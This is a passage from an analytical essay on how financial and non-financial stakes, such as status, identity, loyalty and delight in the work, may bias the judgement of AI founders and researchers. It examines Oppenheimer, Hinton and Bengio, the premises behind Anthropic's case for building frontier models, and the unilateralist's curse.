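| 70% | 37% | 7% |
| 90% | 31% | 18% |

A critic who dislikes the founder can choose 90% and dismiss her, while a friend can choose 50% and find her fairly persuasive, and both can point to a calculation. This is a good reason for people to use suspicious convergence only to decide where to look harder, and to change their confidence only when they find something. Lewis leans this way when he urges readers who may have made the mistake just to "think again".

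But if the founder expects a fair review to lower her confidence, she can't coherently wait for the result before lowering it. Suppose she is 63% confident in her conclusion and thinks a review would leave her at 37% on average. Then she already believes that 63% is too high. She can stay at 63% and still have reason to seek a review only if she expects its good and bad results to balance out, and she shouldn't expect that if she thinks her stake has pushed her estimate upwards.

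She may also have to act before anyone can check. Lewis advises partly discounting the Christian apologist's case even when it seems persuasive and one has found no flaw in it.

I think both the journalist and the founder should lower their confidence somewhat, treat the new figure as rough, and put most of their effort into the check. A single good check can matter more than guesswork about bias. Suppose the journalist is 37% confident in C and then asks a disinterested expert who has studied the question independently. The journalist's confidence rises to 70% if the expert affirms C and falls to 13% if the expert rejects it. A thorough check also makes the founder's motives less relevant, because the journalist no longer has to rely on her for whatever the expert has covered.

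### Decisions that can't be undone

The precision the journalist or the founder needs depends on what they will do with the answer. If being right about C would do as much good as being wrong would do harm, the founder should go ahead when C is more than 50% likely. If being wrong would do nine times as much harm as being right would do good, she needs to be more than 90% sure. None of her estimates so far is above 90%, so in that case she should wait, and she can know this without settling exactly how biased she is.

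A check is more useful when the decision is hard to reverse, since otherwise she can act on a rough estimate and change course when she learns more. Suppose success gains one unit, failure loses one unit, and she is 63% confident of success. Going ahead immediately has an expected value of about 0.26 units. If she first asks the disinterested expert and goes ahead only if the expert agrees, the expected value rises to about 0.43. She should therefore wait for the expert's answer unless the delay would lose her more than 0.17 units.

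She may reply that the delay would be far worse than that, because a reckless competitor will get there first. Sometimes this is true, and then waiting is irreversible too. But this claim also serves her interests, so she should ask someone without shares how urgent the decision is.

It also matters whether other people would bear the harm. Suppose the founder cares as much about success and failure as everyone else does, but also gains half a unit from her shares if she goes ahead, whatever the outcome. By her own reckoning, she should then proceed if C is more than 25% likely, while everyone else would want it to be more than 50% likely. At 37%, she would go ahead and they would object, even if they all agreed about the evidence. Correcting her beliefs for bias would not resolve this conflict. The people who would bear the harm, or someone acting for them, would have to decide how sure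 she needs to be.

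## Stakes other than money: status, identity and love of the work

The founder in the last example gained half a unit from her shares by going ahead, so she would proceed at 25% confidence when everyone else would want more than 50%. Fame, the company of powerful people or an absorbing problem would lower her threshold just as far if she valued it as much as the money, so someone with no equity can have as large a stake as a shareholder.

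J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the Los Alamos laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, left an unusually full record of his non-financial stakes. In April 1954 he testified under oath to a board reviewing whether he should keep his access to secret information. In the transcript edited by Polenberg (2002), *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, his lawyer says that Oppenheimer had spent about half his working time since 1945 volunteering on government boards and committees. If his judgement about nuclear weapons was biased, money was probably not the cause.

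### Status, access and control

People usually keep their access to the powerful only while the powerful find them useful. An adviser who keeps objecting may lose her position, which gives her a motive to believe that she does more good by staying and arguing about details.

Oppenheimer chaired the committee that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons. In October 1949 the committee unanimously opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. President Truman decided in January 1950 to go ahead, and the committee turned to the technical problems. Oppenheimer testified that the moral and political issues were "never again mentioned". This behavior is consistent with fear of losing influence, but also with a belief that an elected president had settled the matter.

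Access is also attractive because its benefits are harder to check than, say, the number of people a charity has helped. Someone who has spent a year near power can always believe that the influence is still to come. Rowe asked himself why a job offering a vague sense of "influence" appealed to him more than a difficult, concrete project. He also noticed that many people he knew were spending more time trying to influence Anthropic's staff than working out how to do good and doing it. They may be right to do so, since persuading one executive could matter a great deal.

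People can also gain status by opposing AI. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, left Google in 2023 and began warning about the technology. According to Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*, the New York Times editorial board then asked him to help design its policies on AI-generated material, Elon Musk called him, and he appeared on CNN, the BBC and *60 Minutes*. Hinton was already eminent, so he may not have wanted any of this. But his warnings brought him attention as well as downsides, which makes them weaker evidence than a conclusion that only harmed him.

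People who want control have a motive to believe that they are the safest people to have it. That motive makes it easier for them to conclude that AI will be dangerous if others control it, so they should build it themselves. OpenAI's founders, for example, fell out over who would control the company.

If five founders each sincerely conclude that the world would be safest with them in charge, at most one of them is right. If founders nearly always reach this conclusion about themselves, an outsider who hears it learns almost nothing about whether it is true.

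An innocent explanation is that each founder knows her own intentions better than her competitors' and might reasonably prefer the person she knows best. But all five can give this reason, so it can't help anyone else choose between them.

### Being good, and seeing the danger first

Most people want to think their work does good. Someone who has spent decades on AI would find it painful to conclude that the work was dangerous, and so has a motive to believe reassuring arguments.

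Yoshua Bengio, another leading researcher on neural networks, described this in 2023 in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which argues that people could lose control of superhuman AI. He understood the argument but went on feeling good about his research, "somehow looking the other way". When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he first looked for its failures. Within a month or two he was increasingly impressed, and by the spring he had signed an open letter asking for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

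He thinks people tend to dismiss such thoughts because they want to see themselves as fundamentally good. "It's like you think you'd been acting well all your life", he told TIME, and then someone tells you that you have been building a bomb.

Bengio also gives an explanation that involves no bias. He had thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, but in 2023 he changed his estimate to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. A danger that might be a century off deserves less attention than one due in ten years, so his concern rose as his estimate shortened. He changed his mind within months, even though he had spent more than two years on a way to make neural networks better at deliberate reasoning, so any wish to feel good about his work did not outweigh strong evidence for long.

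It could still have affected which questions he asked before then. He writes that he never thought to ask whether some knowledge was too dangerous to share. People avoiding an unwelcome answer often fail to ask the question, but so do people who think the problem is remote.

Goldman (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*, reports that by January 2026 Bengio's own new research had improved his outlook "by a big margin". Bengio leads research at LawZero, a nonprofit he created, where he is working on a design for safe AI called Scientist AI. The summary of the interview *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026) mentions critics who doubt that the design would work so well in practice and think it may arrive too late to matter.

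A researcher who was pained to think his research was harmful now believes his research is a remedy. Lewis would call that a suspicious match. It is also what we would expect if a very able researcher moved to the problem he thought most important and made progress on it. Other people's tests of the design will be better evidence than his optimism.

A person who comes to see himself as the first to notice the danger can also find it hard to accept that the danger was exaggerated. This applies to critics of AI too. If he runs an AI company, he may also conclude that the people who understood the danger earliest should build the technology, although noticing a danger and managing it take different skills. At 77, Hinton described warning people as his mission in an interview with Zhao, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. But he doesn't claim to have been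 first, and told The New Yorker that he was "a kind of latecomer to worrying about the risks".

Even self-denial can be part of an identity. Rowe writes that, for him, being demanding has always been essential to effective altruism, and that he would have been foolish to join expecting it to be easy or pleasant. Someone who thinks this way will be drawn to a difficult job with modest pay, so Rowe's choice of a narrow new charity over a comfortable post in San Francisco also suited his values. He partly acknowledges this when he suggests that the movement may not be getting less rigorous, and that he may just fit in less well.

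### Loyalty and work already done

A person who leaves a company or opposes its plans may hurt friends who stay, and those friends are often the people whose judgement she trusts most. Loyalty therefore gives her a reason to stay and to keep any disagreement private.

In 1950, having advised against the hydrogen bomb, Oppenheimer wondered whether someone else should chair a committee that now had to help build it. He raised this with several physicists, and the general advice was to stick together, not to resign and not to change his position. The chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission also objected to his stepping down. Oppenheimer stayed, and told his security hearing board in 1954 that he thought he should do "what was comfortable for the Commission and the committee".

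A chairman should care whether he can work with the people he advises, but their comfort with him doesn't determine whether a man who had opposed the weapon was the right person to oversee advice on building it. His friends urged him to keep both his post and his old opinion, so loyalty can protect dissent in some groups. Which conclusion loyalty favours depends on what a person's friends believe.

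People who have spent years on a project have a motive to believe that the result will be worth having, because abandoning the project would mean admitting that those years produced nothing.

A main reason for building the atomic bomb was the fear that Germany would build one first. When Oppenheimer's lawyer asked him whether the work had changed pace after Germany surrendered in May 1945, he replied that it had sped up, because "we were still more frantic to have the job done". The United States was still fighting Japan, and he said that those working on the bomb wanted it to be available if needed, so the faster pace does not by itself show that the project had outlived its purpose.

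It can also make sense to finish a project that was not worth starting. Suppose a project takes 100 units of effort and brings a benefit of 60. Nobody should begin it, but once people have put in 90 units, they should carry on, because the last 10 will bring the whole benefit. Their earlier effort doesn't make the benefit any larger. If they now estimate the benefit at 120, so that the whole project looks worthwhile, and they have no new evidence, their past work has probably biased their judgement of the project's merit.

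### Delight in the problem

Oppenheimer also gave the best-known description of how an attractive problem can affect a decision: "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". He added that people argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded, as had happened with the atomic bomb. On this account, delight in a problem can lead people to pursue a project without being convinced that it is good, because they put off that question until the thing exists.

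Oppenheimer was explaining why his committee's 1949 advice would probably have been different two years later. In 1949 the members had in mind a single design, which they thought might not work and would be wasteful against all but very large targets. By early 1951 physicists had found a much better one, and he found it hard to imagine the committee writing in the same tone if it had known about it.

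This is hard to reconcile with the committee's reasons. Oppenheimer told the board that its objection was that "we did not like the weapon, not that it couldn't be made". Two members had called it wrong on fundamental ethical principles, and a more elegant design would not make it less wrong. But Oppenheimer also gave a strategic reason for changing his mind. He said that if the members had known what was known later, they would have thought it almost hopeless to keep the weapon from the Soviet Union. An enemy's physicists are likely to find a design that is simple and works, and those qualities also please physicists. Delight in the design and good strategy would therefore have changed the advice in the same direction.

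Oppenheimer's remark was partly a plea of innocence, though people often quote it as a confession. The Commission had accused him of discouraging work on the hydrogen bomb, and it helped his defence to say that physicists go ahead once the design is good enough. The exact wording is also not certain, since the Federation of American Scientists' *Transcript of 1954 Oppenheimer Hearing Declassified in Full* notes that the stenographic record misquotes him in at least one other place.

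Hinton's version is better evidence because he gave it while he was still doing the work. In November 2015 The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* described him talking at a London conference with Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about the dangers of AI. Hinton predicted that political systems would use AI "to terrorize people". When Bostrom asked why he was then doing the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

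Nobody had accused Hinton of anything, and his answer didn't make him look good, so there is little reason to doubt it. He expected harm and carried on without claiming that his research was the best thing for the world, so this isn't an example of suspicious convergence. His delight in the work influenced what he did but didn't make his forecast of the harm more optimistic. It might have affected his forecast of when AI would arrive. He expected it "no sooner than 2070", while the median answer in Bostrom's poll of researchers gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2050. A later date is more comfortable for someone who wants to continue, though one man's guess could easily differ from the median by 20 years for other reasons.

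When Hinton left Google in 2023, he told the New York Times that he partly regretted his life's work. Fortune (2023) quotes him as consoling himself with "the normal excuse" that "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." By calling it an excuse, he implied that it was not why he had done the research. The excuse may still be true, but anyone who relies on it should apply it to the benefits too. If somebody else would have made the useful discoveries, Hinton would deserve little credit for them.

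Most of this testimony came years after the events, and accounts tend to get simpler over time. Newspapers reported that Hinton quit Google so that he could speak freely. He later told Zhao that he had always planned to retire at 75, and that wanting to talk to a reporter affected only the timing. A BBC headline described Bengio as feeling "lost" over his life's work, but he denies saying so. Hinton calls himself a latecomer to the risks, but in 2015 he was already saying that less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. He may mean that he was late to think the problem urgent.

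The testimony shows that intelligent people can understand a danger, keep doing the work that creates it, and later recognise status, self-image or curiosity among their reasons. It can't show how much those reasons mattered, because Oppenheimer, for example, could not observe what he would have advised about an inelegant weapon that worked equally well.

### Researchers who enjoy machine learning

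Michael Dickens, who writes about effective altruism, has applied this worry to people who work on AI safety. Many trained in machine learning and enjoy it, and he observes that they often conclude that machine-learning research is the best way to make AI safe. This research often also makes AI more capable. They might have to stop it if governments paused AI development, so Dickens wonders whether those who oppose a pause do so on ethical grounds or because it would interfere with their careers.

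Skill is the obvious innocent explanation. Someone who has spent ten years learning to train neural networks will probably do more for safety by working on them than by drafting treaties. Some people will also have learned machine learning because they already thought it was the way to make AI safe.

But as with the engineer who thinks her lab ought to exist, a researcher's skill explains only what she should do herself, not why she thinks the field as a whole most needs machine learning or that a pause would be a mistake. Dickens was reporting an impression and had no survey comparing researchers with equally well-informed people in other fields.

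A researcher's choice of projects may show whether enjoyment is affecting her judgement. Some useful safety work is dull, such as repeating another team's test to check the result, and a researcher who chooses by merit should sometimes do it. If the project she considers most important is always the one she finds most interesting, she should suspect that her interest is influencing her choices.

A safety researcher at Google DeepMind told Dickens that he was confident many of his colleagues sincerely cared about preventing catastrophe. He said that they questioned whether their team's strategy focused on it enough, that some willingly gave up credit for their work, and that people who only wanted enjoyable machine learning could find plenty of it elsewhere. These points are good evidence that his colleagues aren't pretending to care, but weaker evidence that enjoyment hasn't shaped their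 strategy. Someone who loves machine learning and fears catastrophe will prefer safety research to ordinary machine learning, but she will also prefer it to campaigning for a pause.

Dickens also complained that people who fear AI describe new evidence of its rapid progress as "exciting", though he couldn't find the examples he remembered. The DeepMind researcher thought they were excited about measuring progress more precisely. He added that anyone who felt the full weight of each advance would burn out, so most people still in the field don't feel it. If he is right, the field keeps the people who can enjoy the work, and their enjoyment is weak evidence of how dangerous the work is.

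### A founder who gives away his shares

Suppose a founder promises all his equity to charity but keeps enough voting rights to control his company. He still says the world is safer if the company builds frontier models. His promise deserves some credit, because a man who mainly wanted to be rich probably wouldn't make it.

Suppose a journalist thinks it equally likely that the founder's main private motive is money, that it is control, or that he has no private motive strong enough to matter. The journalist estimates that a founder who mainly wants money has a 5% chance of making such a promise, and that a founder of either other kind has a 50% chance. Once the founder makes the promise, the probability that money is his main motive falls from 33% to about 5%, and the probability of each other explanation rises from 33% to about 48%. The promise makes money an unlikely main motive, but it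 doesn't help the journalist choose between the other two explanations.

It also leaves part of the founder's stake in place. If money accounts for 0.3 of the half unit in the earlier example and control for 0.2, giving up the money raises his threshold from 25% to 40%. Everyone else would want 50%, so he and they would still disagree about any plan with a chance of success between 40% and 50%.

The gift can give him a new reason to favour growth. If his shares double in value, so does the amount he can give, and he can tell himself that if the company were slower and more cautious, people would die whom his charities might have saved. This is a real consideration, but its weight depends on where the money goes, and he may be inclined to exaggerate it. He also gains admiration, and influence over which causes receive billions of dollars. Until he hands over the shares, he can also change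 his mind.

In a comment on Rowe's post, James Öz quotes Benjamin Todd's observation that effective altruists once treated frugality as a hard-to-fake sign of altruism, and that the sign no longer works. Öz finds it harder to tell who is genuine and who has come for money or status. Giving something up is evidence only about how much a person wants that thing, so living cheaply is little evidence of whether someone wants to be important.

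The journalist should look at what the founder does with his control. He could ask whether the founder would support the same strategy if an equally careful competitor carried it out, or would merge with that competitor and take a junior post. A refusal isn't proof of vanity, because ordinary investors might drop every precaution that reduced profits if the founder gave them his votes, so keeping the votes could be the responsible choice. That reason is much weaker if he could give them to trustees who own no shares and can stop a release. If he rejects this option too, he should explain why his own judgement is safer than the trustees', without assuming that he is right about the company.

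### More serious than money, or too common to matter?

The usual remedies for a conflict of interest work badly for these stakes. An employee can't declare, value and sell her pride in having foreseen a danger, or ten years of friendship, the way she can her shares. Some stakes are also embarrassing to admit. Dickens has heard some people say they want AI to arrive quickly because it might let them live forever, and he suspects that most people with this motive keep it secret.

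Non-financial stakes may also matter more as people get richer. Another million dollars changes little for someone who has $100 million, but losing her position or discovering that her life's work was harmful could still hurt a great deal. If so, the richer founders are, the less their shareholdings show about what influences their judgment.

However, everyone has an identity, friends and work they enjoy. If a critic can find such a stake in everyone, biased or not, finding it is no evidence of bias. The same kind of stake can also explain opposite conclusions. A person can gain status by running an AI company or by warning about one, and loyalty can make someone silent or stubborn, so a critic who picks the stake after hearing the conclusion will always find one that fits.

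This objection defeats vague accusations, but it doesn't show that the stakes have no effect. In Little and Nunnari's experiment, people who knew which side they would have to argue read the evidence differently, although they had no other reason to care which side won. And while everyone has an identity, few people have one that depends on a particular company being good for the world. A critic can test for such effects fairly by naming the stake and the conclusion it favours before looking at what people believe, and then comparing people who know equally much but differ in the stake. For instance, the critic could check whether researchers become more willing to delay a release after moving from designing models to testing them, and less willing after moving the other way.

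Outsiders can rarely make that comparison for a particular person, so they should give little weight to a bare claim that a founder loves power or a researcher loves her work. The founder or researcher herself has less excuse to ignore such a motive. She can recall which result she was hoping for and ask someone who would not be disappointed by a different one to check her estimate.

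## The argument that safety-minded people should build frontier models

A founder who fears advanced AI and builds it anyway usually has an argument for doing so, and other people can check that argument without guessing at her motives. Anthropic has put its version in writing at least twice. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why the company exists. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes the values the company wants its AI model, Claude, to have. Its opening statement of the company's mission describes developing AI, a technology the company considers dangerous, as "a calculated bet".

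Neither document sets out the bet as numbered steps, but together they suggest these premises:

1. Powerful AI is coming whatever any one company does.
2. Research on making it safe needs frontier models.
3. Work on frontier models needs commercial revenue.
4. A careful company at the frontier can shape the industry's norms and the law.
5. The extra push the company gives to the race does less harm than its research and influence do good.

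The conclusion is that people who care about safety should build frontier models.

The fifth premise is mostly implicit. In the 2023 essay, Anthropic describes a trade-off between speeding up dangerous technology and falling too far behind to do useful research, but does not estimate how bad either would be. The conclusion depends on such an estimate, because the first four premises could be true of a company that does more harm than good.

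### Is powerful AI coming regardless?

Anthropic cites fast and predictable progress as evidence. The computing power used to train the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, and some of the company's founders had worked out "scaling laws", which describe how models improve with more computing power and data. Models had already overcome several expected obstacles, such as logical reasoning. Training a leading model still cost far less than the Large Hadron Collider, so there was plenty of room to spend more.

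This is good evidence that AI will keep improving if companies keep investing. It doesn't show that companies would have invested as much without the people making the argument. Those people had also led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI. The journalist Karen Hao, who has written a history of OpenAI, argues that no other company invested this heavily in scaling until ChatGPT succeeded. Google had invented the design behind these models, but its leaders rejected an internal proposal to pool computing power for one giant model. If Hao is right, powerful AI might have come some years later without OpenAI, leaving more time for safety research and legislation.

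Her evidence covers the years before 2023. Now that several large companies train frontier models, losing one would delay powerful AI by less. The premise is therefore more plausible for someone founding a lab today than it was in 2020, partly because earlier founders acted on it.

Even if no single company can stop powerful AI, companies could stop together, or governments could force them to. Anthropic acknowledges that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. A founder who relies on the first premise is betting that this coordination won't happen.

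People have made this kind of bet before. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that splitting uranium might produce an enormous explosion. He resolved to tell nobody, but when war broke out he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

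Rotblat couldn't see what German physicists were doing, but an AI founder can see much of what her competitors do. When a leading lab suspends training or holds back a model, as happened in 2026, outsiders can measure how long the others take to match it. If they need only weeks, one company's restraint makes little difference to when powerful AI arrives, as the argument assumes. A lag of a year or more would cast doubt on that premise.

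### Does safety research need frontier models?

TIME's *Inside Anthropic* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as calling the dangers of AI "an empirical question". He thinks answering it requires building and studying powerful systems.

The 2023 essay gives more detailed reasons. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in models close to human ability. Some safety methods work only with large models. One is debate, in which AI models argue with each other to help a person judge their answers. Researchers also need to learn whether a method that works on today's models will still work on larger ones. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only work on them can produce convincing evidence of the danger. A footnote adds that paying to use another company's model over the internet isn't enough, because researchers need to look inside a model and retrain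 it.

However, Anthropic reports in the same essay that it has made progress using small language models in interpretability, which means working out how a model computes its answers. To study deception, it proposes training bad tendencies into models too weak to do harm, and says it does not plan to do this with models that could do serious harm.

Even research that needs a frontier model only needs access to one. A researcher could get that access by joining an existing lab, or a government could require companies to give outside researchers access. The premise supports founding a new company only if these routes are closed or much worse. And if a year-old model is good enough for most of the research, a safety-motivated lab could stay a year behind the frontier and speed up the race much less.

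As of late 2026, the premise that safety research needs frontier models is the easiest one to test. Researchers with no stake in a lab could take the safety results that frontier labs have published over the past two years and try to reproduce each one on weaker models that anyone can download. The share they couldn't reproduce would roughly show how much of the work needed a frontier model. The test would miss dangers that no model shows yet, which are the ones that worry Anthropic most.

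### Does the work need commercial revenue?

Anthropic's constitution says that commercial success lets the company study frontier models and gives it more influence over policy and industry norms. Few charities could pay to build such models. In 2023, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic was telling investors its next one would require a billion dollars of spending over 18 months.

Governments could fund a frontier lab without expecting a profit. The essay's own comparison, the Large Hadron Collider, was built with public money and has no product to sell. But a founder can't make a government fund her, so she is probably right that a frontier lab needs customers or investors who expect to make money.

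Relying on revenue also constrains a company, because its products have to keep up with its competitors' and investors who have put in billions expect growth. Lawfare, a website about law and national security, asks whether Anthropic can keep training Claude on judgement and values if it has to follow OpenAI into selling to consumers. In *Anthropic*, a public note on the 2023 essay, Matuschak objects that the essay never discusses anyone's incentives. He thinks the founders, funders and employees will all face enormous pressure to accelerate, so a claim that they will resist it needs a long justification.

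The essay does describe a case in which Anthropic would have to act against its commercial interest. In what it calls a pessimistic scenario, AI safety is essentially unsolvable, and Anthropic's job would be to gather the evidence, warn the world and help prevent the development of dangerous AI. It would have to tell its shareholders that its main line of business had no future. The more money the company makes, the more the people who decide whether the evidence is good enough would lose by accepting it.

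Outsiders could test whether a lab's revenue serves safety by comparing how fast its revenue and its spending on safety research grow. If revenue rises tenfold while that spending only doubles, most of the new money is paying for something else. The lab could publish these figures and let an auditor check them. The test requires an agreed definition of safety research, since work that makes a model more reliable also makes it easier to sell.

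### Can a careful company shape norms and law?

Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists setting the industry's standard for safety and "driv[ing] others to do the same" among the company's values. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". According to TIME, the company pledged not to release models above certain ability levels until it had strong enough safeguards, and Amodei hoped that competitors would make similar pledges and that governments would eventually make them binding.

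OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies. This is some of the best evidence for the fourth premise, although all three companies were under pressure from governments and might have written such policies anyway.

Matuschak asks why other labs would take notice of Anthropic's safety work, and finds no answer in the essay. One possible answer is that companies copy whatever their customers or regulators reward. In that case, they will readily copy better products and safety measures that are cheap or popular, but may not copy expensive safety measures. A founder can't assume that competitors will follow her company's safety policies closely but ignore its powerful models. Claiming more influence under the fourth premise therefore makes it harder for her to claim, under the fifth, that her company barely affects the race.

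Influence over the law has a similar problem. A company that understands the technology can help legislators write better rules, but it can also steer them towards rules it already meets. Some critics think people should treat policy work at AI companies as ordinary corporate lobbying.

Someone could test the premise by listing the safety measures that cost the leading company money or slowed it down, then checking how many its competitors adopted within a year. They could also check what competitors did when the company weakened its own policy. If competitors lowered their standards too, the company does shape norms, but it can weaken them as well as strengthen them. To test the company's influence on law, people with no stake in the outcome could compare drafts of a bill from before and after its suggestions and judge which would have protected the public better.

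### How large is the extra push?

The 2023 essay describes some ways the company tries to limit how much it speeds up the race. The company generally doesn't publish research that makes models more capable, and it used the first version of Claude for safety research before releasing it to the public. A founder can also argue that one more company adds little to a race that several large companies have already joined.

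A bolder argument is that speeding up can make AI safer. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, described a worry there about "hardware overhang". If AI develops slowly while computing power keeps growing, someone could later use all the spare hardware at once, causing a sudden, disruptive jump in progress. Looking back, he thought the effect was real and guessed that it outweighed all the extra work the safety community would have done if progress had been slower. But a reckless company could use the same argument. Buying more chips also encourages manufacturers to make more, so part of the spare hardware would not have existed without the AI companies' demand.

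Critics say Anthropic has advanced the frontier more than people expected. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the charge that the company's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that it would not push the frontier, then released models that the company described as doing so.

The fifth premise also compares time lost with safety gained, so a founder needs to measure both in a common unit. Suppose each extra year of preparation before powerful AI arrives would reduce the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points. The founder in an earlier example had a 30% chance of leading the industry, and her leadership would lower the risk by ten points, an expected gain of three points. Her company then does more good than harm only if it brings powerful AI forward by less than 18 months. If she is half as likely to lead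 as she thinks, the limit is nine months.

Outsiders could look at whether competitors bring forward their releases or raise their spending soon after the company launches a model, and at internal documents that explain why. But they can't see what those competitors would have done without the company, so estimates of how much it sped them up will probably still depend on judgement at the end of 2026.

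### Five premises at 80%

Suppose the founder is 80% confident in each of the five premises. If the premises are independent and the argument needs them all, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. To be 80% confident in the whole argument, she would have to be almost 96% confident in each premise.

The premises aren't independent. A company that earns a lot of money is more likely to influence its industry, which raises the chance that the third and fourth premises are both true. But an influential company is less likely to give only a small push, which lowers the chance that the fourth and fifth are both true. If she knows only that each premise is 80% likely, the chance that all five are true could be anywhere from zero to 80%.

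She may not need all five premises either. Research and influence are separate benefits, and one of them might be enough to justify the company. If the argument needs the first, third and fifth premises but only one of the other two, and all five are independent, the chance that it works rises to about 49%. She could also be right to build for a reason that isn't on the list. The 33% is the chance that this particular argument is sound, and it is still a useful warning against feeling sure of a conclusion because each of the five claims behind it is plausible.

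The calculation also assumes that 80% is the right figure for each premise. A founder would like all five to be true, though for different reasons:

| Premise | Why a founder would want it to be true | How well outsiders can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI is coming regardless | She is less to blame for it | Partly |
| Safety research needs frontier models | She can work on the most interesting models | Fairly well |
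| The work needs revenue | Getting rich helps the mission | Well for costs, less well for side effects |
| A careful company shapes norms and law | Her power serves the public | Partly and slowly |
| The extra push is small | She does more good than harm | Poorly |

Imagining a founder who cares nothing about safety can show which premises a safety-minded founder would want to be true anyway. The indifferent founder would still welcome the third premise, because she wants revenue, and the fourth, because it is a reason to give her influence. The first and fifth would help her answer critics. She would have little use for the second, though a researcher who loves large models would like it.

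A single wish could therefore inflate several estimates, and the small errors would multiply, as they did in the seven-part safety case. If the founder gave each of the five premises 80% when the right figure was 70%, the chance that all five hold is about 17%, roughly half what she thought.

### The convergence critique

The premises leave out that people who feared AI have made this argument before, and each time concluded that the world needed another lab with them in charge. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had founders who worried about the dangers of advanced AI. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was writing about superintelligence before the company existed. After Google bought DeepMind, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI, partly because they distrusted Google's control of the technology. Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI because they distrusted its leaders.

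The convergence critique is the objection that a safety-motivated lab's case for building frontier models is what its founders' interests would have produced anyway. As an argument of its own, it runs roughly like this:

1. The founders of successive labs each concluded that the world needed them in particular to lead one.
2. The case for each later lab rested partly on the failings of an earlier one, so by the founders' own account the strategy had already gone wrong at least once.
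3. The conclusion offered each group power, absorbing work and possibly great wealth, whether or not it was true.
4. So the fact that a new group of founders has reached it is weak evidence that it is true.

The latest founders may still be right, but they need a reason to expect better results than earlier founders got. Good intentions aren't enough, because the earlier founders claimed them too. A legal structure that takes control away from the founders if they break their promises would be a better reason, provided it works under pressure.

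The founders could reply that each lab was a good idea when it began and only went wrong later. If that is true, the new lab might go wrong later too. Each lab also strengthened the next founders' argument, because another competitor at the frontier makes it more likely that powerful AI will be built whether or not they start a lab. Even if every founder was right that one more lab would do little harm, the labs together could have done a great deal of harm.

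The main weakness of the critique is that its sample includes only people who founded labs, all of whom thought their lab was worth founding. It leaves out people who feared AI, considered starting a company and decided against it. If nearly everyone who feared AI founded a lab when they had the chance, self-interest would be a good explanation. But we might see the same series of labs if only three in a hundred did, even if none of the hundred were biased.

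### How an unselfish group can start a harmful lab

Bostrom and colleagues explain how this could happen with the example of a group of people who could each start the same venture alone. Each wants only the common good and goes ahead if she thinks the venture's value is positive. Her estimate is the true value plus a random error that is as likely to be negative as positive.

Suppose the true value is −1, so the venture is harmful, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging the venture to be good. If N people judge it independently, the chance that at least one of them starts it is:

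P = 1 − 0.841ᴺ

The chance that at least one person goes ahead is 16% with one person, about 50% with four, and 82% with ten. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. Whether the venture happens depends on the most favourable estimate in the group, which is more likely to be too high in a larger group.

Nobody in the model is selfish or biased, and self-interest would increase the risk. If the prospect of running a company raised everyone's estimate by half a standard deviation, the chance that at least one of four people would start the harmful venture would rise from 50% to 77%. So an observer can't tell from the founding of a harmful lab alone whether ambition or bad luck was responsible, and the founder can't show that her decision was right by showing that her motives were pure.

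The model assumes that the venture's value doesn't depend on who undertakes it, but founders of safety-motivated labs think it depends heavily on who is in charge. Even so, if 20 people each estimate the value of a lab they would lead themselves, the ones who go ahead will still tend to be those who overestimated their own. Their errors are also unlikely to be independent, since people in the field read the same essays and work for the same companies. Shared errors give the group fewer separate chances of producing a wildly optimistic estimate, but they also make its agreement less reassuring.

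A founder can correct for the curse much as a careful bidder does at an auction. The winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value, so a sensible bidder offers less than her own estimate. Similarly, the founder should estimate her lab's value on the assumption that everyone else who could have started it judged it harmful.

The correction can be large. Suppose the true values of such ventures vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and estimates have errors with the same standard deviation. Her estimate is 1. From this alone, she should expect a true value of 0.5, because about half of a high estimate is usually luck. If she then learns that three equally informed people each made an estimate below zero, she should expect about −0.4. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, under the same assumptions but with everyone using the same rule, people should act only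 if their estimate exceeds 0.54 when two of them could act, or 1 when four could.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which asks people in this position to hold back enough to cancel the curse, by discussing the decision with the others, adjusting their own estimates or deferring to someone else. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that the principle does badly when applied to history, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. The objection is serious if the principle would have stopped many good ventures. It is less reassuring about AI, because a venture that could cause a catastrophe might do more harm than many successful ones did good, and nobody could undo it.

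The curse also supports the founder's case, because it applies whenever one member of a group can spoil something that needs everyone's cooperation. If a pause depended on all the leading companies, the company that saw the least danger could break the agreement, even if it too wanted only the common good. This makes a voluntary pause less likely to last and powerful AI more likely to come regardless, though it is also a reason for governments to make a pause compulsory. Founding labs doesn't have the reverse problem, since one person who declines to start a lab doesn't stop anyone else from starting one.

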